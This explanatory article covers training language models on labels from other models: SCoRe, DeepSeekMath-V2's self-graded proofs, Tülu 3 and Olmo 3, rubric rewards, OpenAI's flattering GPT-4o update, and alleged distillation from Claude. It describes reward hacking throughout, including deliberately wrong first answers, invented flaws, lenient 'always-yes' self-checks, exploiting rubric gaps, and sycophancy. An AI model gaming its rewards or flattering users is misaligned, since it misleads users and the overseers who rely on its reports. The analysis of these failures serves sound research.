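Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practises on its own current answers. It does not automatically avoid the second. A model can earn the full reward by learning to correct mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and ordinary reinforcement learning led to the latter. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

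1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore has to improve by revising.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer's reward is:

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

If α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one. Adding the reward for the first answer gives a total of 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and only 2 for two right answers, so the model could earn more reward by getting the first one wrong on purpose. There is little sign that it did, since first answers improved on maths, and in a separate experiment on code their accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 52.4%.

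Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, the difference between losing 11.2 points through revision before training and gaining 4.4 after it. Most of the improvement comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the 500 test problems, the model trained with SCoRe fixed 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. The gain held up against simply taking more attempts. With a total of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

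SCoRe needs correct answers or program tests during training, but afterwards the model relies on its own judgement. The researchers trained it for only one revision, and more checking does not always help. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a Qwen model whose use of self-correction phrases rose from about one to about 25 per solution during reinforcement learning. Nearly half of its solutions kept looping over the same reasoning, and 24% of those were correct, compared with 53% of the others. The looping solutions may have been to harder problems, but most of them still did not reach a correct answer.

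### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its self-graded proofs

Proofs can't be graded with an answer key alone, because the reasoning itself has to be right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, then used it to train a model that writes them.

The first model, the verifier, lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). During training, its reward is one minus the distance between its score and a human expert's. With this reward alone, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score, even if it invented the problems it listed. The researchers therefore added a meta-verifier, also trained on expert scores, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied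 by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. That improvement is partly circular because the meta-verifier's judgement was also part of the verifier's reward.

The proof-writing model started as a poor critic of its own work. It tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it finish each proof with a self-evaluation and rewarded both parts:

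reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-evaluation

The proof score comes from the verifier. If the self-evaluation is otherwise perfect, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting that a proof has failed therefore earns more than claiming that it works, but fixing it earns more still.

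As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for human experts to find. The researchers automated the labelling by having the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every report of a flaw. A proof received the score given by the harshest reports if enough of them held up, and a 1 if no reported flaw held up. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers checked them and found that they matched expert judgement well.

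For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs using the criticisms from these checks, producing 512 new versions per round. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A single model does all the writing and checking, without an answer key or a proof assistant.

Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and it usually identified the real flaws in the others. These results are far beyond anything GPT-4 achieved by prompting, and show that a model can learn to correct its own reasoning without outside help when answering. The model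 did need expert labels to get started, and an enormous amount of computation per problem.

### Outside checks and self-verification

Other systems use a proof assistant for the final check, such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The proof has to be in a formal language, but once Lean accepts it, nobody has to trust the model's judgement of the reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad this way, and Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2. Tests can check code in a similar way, but they only cover the cases someone thought to include.

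Research from 2026 suggests that training a model on its own checks, without such a program, can work but easily goes wrong. He et al. found that self-verification kept improving a model, without the collapse they saw with majority votes, on a task where checking is much easier than solving. They call this evidence preliminary. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studied a model that checks its own answers against a list of requirements, and warns of an "always-yes collapse" in which the model approves nearly everything. The model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it writes most easily, and training can raise its reward by making the check more lenient instead of improving the answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 is partly protected against this because a lenient self-score earns less reward when the separately trained verifier disagrees.

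A small amount of outside information can help a good deal. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a checker had access to tools, but only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas discarding every answer it rejected made results worse. In another experiment, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random.

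## What AI developers report about using model labels

OpenAI no longer offers the model that Peng and colleagues chose as their labeller. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired and retiring models, gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the first public version of GPT-4. The June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo were due to shut down on October 23, 2026, and by November neither was on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown. These dates apply to the API, which developers use to run labelling jobs.

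The models that replaced GPT-4 as a labeller are also being retired. GPT-4.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which labelled data for the two open projects described below, will both shut down on January 14, 2027. Their labels will remain, but nobody will be able to use the standard API to recheck a doubtful pair with the same model or test how a different prompt would have changed its judgements. Developers can avoid this problem by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

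Developers' papers are good evidence of which labellers they have adopted but much weaker evidence of label quality, because a developer may pick a labeller for its price or convenience.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and recipes for its open models. For *Tulu 3* (2024), it updated the UltraFeedback method. GPT-4o replaced the earlier judge and scored answers from an updated pool of models on the same four aspects. The rejected answer was again chosen at random from the lower-scoring ones. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 271,000 pairs, none of which had human preference labels. A final round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks.

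According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, labelling with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents per pair. At Lambert's lowest estimate of $1 per label, human labels for the same pairs would have cost $271,000.

The developers had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o. The average was 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. The developers then chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. The test suggests that the choice among these judges hardly mattered, but it can't show that their labels were right, since an error common to all five would have affected every policy.

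For part of the data, the developers added constraints that a program could verify to ordinary instructions, then used a program to check whether the preferred answers met them. Of more than 66,000 preferred answers, only about 26,000 did. The labels may still have been correct, because an answer that breaks one rule can be the best of four, but most of these pairs trained the policy to prefer an answer that disobeyed the instruction. The developers still put the unfiltered pairs in the final mix, because training on the filtered ones improved instruction-following by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average.

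For *Olmo 3*, a later family of models from the same institute, the developers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. This brought no improvement over their older data:

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the four | 56.3 |
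| Also taking the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large Qwen model over small one, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

The developers suspect that the newer models' answers were all so good that the preferred and rejected ones differed little. Deliberately adding bad answers helped more than upgrading the judge. Judged pairs and pairs made without a judge improved different skills, so the final mix contains about 125,000 of each, plus 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

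These averages don't measure sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which is roughly how often it goes along with a user who is wrong. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the Qwen pairs alone, so a judge may have some value that the benchmark scores don't measure.

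The developers measured length bias and found that in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, so for chat and multi-turn conversations they kept only pairs that differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, especially in maths, but staff who read the answers nearly always preferred the less verbose model. The developers chose that model, which also did better after reinforcement learning. People labelled none of these pairs, but the institute used human judgement, along with benchmark scores and answer length, to decide which model to release.

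In that last stage, most rewards come from automatic checks. A program compares maths answers with a known solution, runs code against tests, and verifies constraints such as a word limit. These tasks make up about 80% of the 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. For the rest, which are general chat, Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one exists.

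The automatic checks also depend partly on models. For several of the coding datasets, a model wrote both the solutions and the tests. The developers kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and discarded the tests that the solution failed. If the model misread the problem in the same way when writing the solution and a test, the faulty test would be kept and would penalise correct programs.

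### From comparisons to rubrics

A comparison produces one verdict on everything at once, and leaves the labeller to decide what matters. A rubric lists the requirements first, and the judge gives a grade for each. Suppose a user wants a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler. The rubric might require the letter to describe the fault (weight 5), ask for a repair by a certain date (weight 4) and stay under 200 words (weight 1). The score is often a weighted average:

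score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here c is the credit for each requirement and w is its weight. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge gives each requirement a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1, unless a program can check it instead. A letter that describes the fault, asks for a repair "soon" and has 150 words, as counted by a program, would score (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.8.

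Each prompt still needs a rubric, and a model often writes it. For *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five weighted requirements per prompt before training began, based on seven answers from the Nectar dataset that GPT-4 had ranked from best to worst. GPT-4's preferences can therefore continue to influence new models through these rubrics after its shutdown.

Other projects derive their grading criteria from people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics based on human preferences, then has a large Qwen model grade the reports. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Rubrics as Rewards that derives the criteria from answers by experts or strong models, so an expert can set the standard for grading thousands of attempts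 by writing one good answer. The survey also reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses explicit criteria for success and tool use when generating training data and during reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in replacing human labels. DeepSeek still uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has dropped the usual reward model trained on many human labels. Instead, the model being trained grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek says this works better and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its description of the method doesn't give the number of annotations or a comparison with a conventional reward model. When the same network writes and grades, it may miss its own errors or become too lenient. The human annotations presumably help prevent this,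 so their number and coverage matter.

The three projects that describe their labels in most detail divide the work as follows:

| Project | Models | People | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o scores answers for preference pairs | No preference labels in the final mix | Rewards in the last stage |
| Olmo 3 | GPT-4.1 judges about half the preference pairs; Qwen3 32B scores chat | No preference labels; staff help choose the final model | Maths, code and precise instructions |
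| DeepSeek-V4 | The model grades its own answers against rubrics | A "minimal" set of annotations | Tasks with rules or tests |

The best evidence for training on rubrics is Goel and colleagues' study, in which experts usually preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's. The study did not compare rubrics with ordinary preference labels, so it does not show which is better.

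*Writer-R1* (2026) compares sources of rubrics. A small model, RubricGen-4B, learned to write them from 19,000 examples produced by a larger Qwen model. Three DeepSeek models then used either its rubrics or human-curated ones to revise pieces of writing, with these overall scores:

| Model doing the writing | Human-curated rubrics | RubricGen-4B's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
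| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.838 | 0.864 |

The model-written rubrics did at least as well, and they always beat answering without a rubric. But these results may not carry over to training, because a policy that trains against rubric scores for thousands of steps has far more opportunity to exploit a rubric's gaps than a model that reads the rubric once while revising.

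Rubrics also have trouble separating answers of similar quality, which matters because of how reinforcement learning now commonly works. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. In Olmo 3, the strength of the push is:

advantage = answer's reward − average reward of the group

Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 have advantages of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If the judge raises all four scores by the same amount, the advantages don't change. But if all four answers score 0.8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Such ties are likely with only three levels of credit and a handful of requirements. Some researchers have therefore gone back to comparisons. The survey describes two methods, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL, that repeatedly compare the answers in a group and turn the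 results into rewards.

### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI publishes much less about its labels than these open projects do, but it described its training in unusual detail after an update went wrong. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It started withdrawing the update three days later.

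OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual training procedure. Supervised fine-tuning uses ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". Reinforcement learning then combines several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI does not explain which signals come from people, models or automatic checks.

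The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A small example illustrates how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
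|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

With the larger weight on ratings, training favours the flattering reply, even though neither signal has changed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not publish a test that isolated the ratings from the other changes, such as those involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so the ratings' exact contribution is unknown.

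OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on evidence similar to the user ratings used in training. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. But if users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on them. Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty when GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the grades.

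Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat flattery and similar problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It still says user ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

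The episode is a reason not to assume that human feedback is safer than model labels. Users who rate replies about their own business ideas have a personal stake in the answer, unlike paid labellers or a model with a rubric. Expert testers caught what the users' ratings had not shown, so the value of human feedback depends on which people a company asks and what it asks them.

The Anthropic and Google research described earlier does not show how the companies label data for their 2026 models, because the Constitutional AI paper is from 2022 and Lee and colleagues' experiment used PaLM 2.

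### Labels from a competitor's model

A developer that takes labels from another company's model depends on that company's rules as well as its prices. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

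Most of the activity Anthropic describes concerned coding, reasoning and tool use. But it says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, and Anthropic does not say how many were for grading. Even a fraction of these could be useful to a developer, since Tülu 3 trained on only 271,000 pairs.

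Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, and it used the statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly complained to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

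DeepSeek's later description of a model that grades itself is consistent with Anthropic's account, because a company could use Claude's grades to train or test its own grader, then use that grader for the main training run. Anthropic does not link the exchanges to any particular DeepSeek model, so it is unknown whether Claude's grades influenced DeepSeek-V4. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek thought the grades were worth some trouble to obtain, but that does not show how accurate they were.

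Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It lists large volumes, repetitive prompts and a focus on valuable skills as signs of abuse, but an ordinary labelling job has all three. When GPT-4o scored answers for Tülu 3, for example, it received much the same instructions hundreds of thousands of times. The alleged campaigns differ most clearly from ordinary labelling in their use of fake accounts and their evasion of regional limits.

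Peng and colleagues released their GPT-4 data for non-commercial research only. Such restrictions can still apply when later projects reuse the data, and Olmo 3's developers removed supervised fine-tuning examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. Using an open model as the judge avoids needing access to a competitor's service. In the Tülu 3 comparison, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o differed by only 0.1 points, which suggests that using an open judge may reduce performance very little.
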